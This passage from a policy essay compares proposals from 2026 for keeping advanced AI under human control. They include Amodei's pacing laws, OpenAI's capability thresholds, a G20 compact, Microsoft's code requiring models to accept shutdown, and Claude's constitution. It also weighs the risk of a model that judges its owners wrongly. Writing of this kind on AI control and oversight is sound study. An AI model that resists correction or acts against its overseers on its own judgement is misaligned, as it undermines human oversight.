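MacAskill and Hadshar do not think it essential to include every country. Giving a hundred million people a say, instead of one ruler, multiplies the number represented by a hundred million. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by a further factor of about ten. They conclude that avoiding a dictator matters far more for moral diversity than including the whole world.

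The strength of this argument depends on what representation is for. The hypothetical coalition in the table has 800 million people, a tenth of humanity.

| Measure | One ruler | Coalition of 800 million | All 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude above one person | 0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of humanity with a say | Almost none | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of including a moral view held by one person in a million | 0.0001% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
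| Chance of including a view held by one person in a billion | 0.0000001% | 55% | 99.97% |

If the aim is to include somebody with the right moral view, and one in a million people has it, the coalition does as well as the whole world. This comparison suits the argument best, because MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that such a small minority might get most of what it wanted through trade. But the last two rows assume that the coalition is a random sample of humanity. Democracies share a lot of history, and a view that is common in one part of the world may have hardly any supporters among them. Including a minority also doesn't guarantee it influence. People with a one-in-a-million view would never win a seat on the governing board, so they would need secure property and the right to trade, whatever the voting rules were.

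The second row matters most if the aim is to give people control over their rulers. The coalition would leave nine-tenths of humanity subject to a power they could not check. Pettit would say that the coalition dominated them even if it promised to respect their sovereignty, unless they could enforce that promise.

MacAskill and Hadshar add that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither arrangement would represent. This point alone cannot support their preference, because it makes the step from a dictator to a coalition look just as small. Their practical arguments are better. The United States would probably refuse to join a project that gave it so little power, and might then go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The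 figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project, which is still a large minority for a coalition whose main purpose is to prevent autocracy.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies and the British prime minister set out plans for keeping AI under control. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the most detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants companies to slow AI development but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

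According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's CEO asks for laws based on five principles. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. The government or its approved testers would examine models and could block unacceptably dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Companies could not proceed with a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the safety standards for that level.

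The wait alone would add little time, at most about two and a half years over ten generations of models with a 90-day wait each. The power to extend it could matter much more, because a regulator could then decide at the end of each short delay whether to have another, as MacAskill hopes a leading country will do. Amodei's plan leaves existing governments in charge, and an American regulator would have no authority over a laboratory in China. He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China separately.

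Critics have questioned who would enforce a slowdown and whether slowing down is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this by letting public authorities block models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would audit them and judge whether they were adequate, since a company could comply with a report that revealed little. US Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Goertzel's premise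 against very long constraints on technology would count against a permanent ban, although a later Congress could repeal it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal is close to Goertzel's wish for a machine only mildly cleverer than humans, but Altman and Brockman would limit every company's products and would not put any of them in charge.

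They would set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives a one-in-eight chance to the word that comes next has a perplexity of about eight, and better models have lower figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the next threshold. The limits could buy time if every leading developer observed them, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not name a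 body that would make that decision for it.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham calls on nations to agree on a permanent principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

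The word "always" goes further than MacAskill or Goertzel would. MacAskill allows that humans might gradually hand moral judgement to machines over a very long time, and Goertzel's Nanny is supposed to end by giving power to a more intelligent AI. Permanent human control would rule out both. Ord's approach would suit a principle like this better, because it holds that even the most important rules should be extremely hard to overturn but not permanent. The principle also doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so a dictator with obedient machines would satisfy it. Burnham says elsewhere in the announcement that elected governments should shape AI's future, but the four guardrails do not require it.

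Burnham told the committee that the principles were the start of a conversation, with Britain as convenor, not enforcer. The United States, whose cooperation matters most, may not want them. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His administration has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps countries react to an accident but does not slow AI development.

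Two companies have written rules for the models themselves. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 but had not yet trained any model on it. The code requires models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*, 2026). It overrides the policies of businesses that deploy a model, and those policies override users' instructions. A model must fail at a task if completing it would break a rule (Digital Trends, *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*). Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives cannot ensure alignment (NDTV Profit, *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*).

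The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 deals more directly with who rules. Like Davidson and his co-authors, it warns that AI could replace the many people whose help a power grab has always needed. It asks Claude to refuse to help with a power grab, as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people gaining it are using a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account.

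These two documents favor different approaches. A model that obeys whoever is in charge is easy to correct but useful to a plotter, while one that refuses to help a plotter must judge its owners and may judge them wrongly. Microsoft limits the danger of obedience by forbidding its models to assist with persecution or mass surveillance of civilians, whatever a customer wants. Anthropic's rule covers refusing to help, which is much less dangerous than letting a model act against people it distrusts. But neither document binds the company that wrote it, since each company trains its own models and could rewrite its own document.

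| Proposal | Does it buy time? | Does it settle who rules? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated short pauses | Yes, while people keep renewing them | Only if they also agree a constitution | The leading country, on itself |
| Convention on the intelligence explosion | A month at first | Possibly, by treaty | Mainly the United States |
| Democratic AGI coalition | Only if it uses its lead to go slowly | Yes, for a fixed term | Its member governments |
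| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Yes | No | The states that sign it |
| Amodei's laws | A little, unless the regulator extends the wait | No | National regulators |
| OpenAI's limits | Yes, if every leading developer complies | No | Not specified |
| Manchester Compact | Not directly | Humans, but not which ones | Still to be negotiated |
| Microsoft's code | No | No | Microsoft |
| Claude's constitution | No | It opposes illegitimate rulers | Anthropic, through training |

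### Enforcement between rivals

Without a single enforcer, countries would have to hold one another to an agreement. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill is fairly hopeful that they could. He thinks political leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because people at the top have the most to lose from upheaval. He also thinks that if one country secretly sped up, its rival's spies would soon find out. The rival could then speed up too, which gives both sides a reason not to cheat.

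His reasoning works only if no single act of cheating can decide the contest. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both go slowly. A country that breaks away gains 5 in the first year, then 1 a year after its rival responds. Keeping the agreement is better for a country that gives each year more than half the weight of the year before. Suppose breaking away also has a 40 per cent chance of leaving the country dominant, in which case it continues to gain 5 a year. Keeping the agreement is then better only if the country gives each year more than 83 per cent of the weight of the year before. If the chance of dominance is 50 per cent, even a perfectly patient country does no better by keeping the agreement.

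An agreement between rivals is therefore most likely to last if it limits activities that could make one of them dominant and that outsiders can see. MacAskill thinks limits on software would be hard to enforce, but spies and satellites can count power stations and chip factories, and countries could agree to build only so many a year. They could also agree not to claim resources in space. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured even a small part of the energy that misses the Earth could outgrow all the others without a war.

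Sharing the benefits of superintelligence could also make countries less tempted to seize them all. MacAskill suggests that the United States might promise to share them and to respect China's sovereignty, because having 80 per cent of an enormous prize is better than an 80 per cent chance of having all of it. The expected share is the same either way, so the guaranteed share is better only for a country that would gain much less from the last 20 per cent than it would lose by getting nothing. That is plausible if the country wants comfort and safety, but less so if it wants supremacy.

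Smaller countries have some power to enforce such promises. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and new factories take years to build. MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. He suggests that America's democratic allies strengthen their position by building more data centres and chip factories of their own. Their bargaining power would shrink once the leading country could make everything it needed, so they would have to win any lasting guarantees before then.
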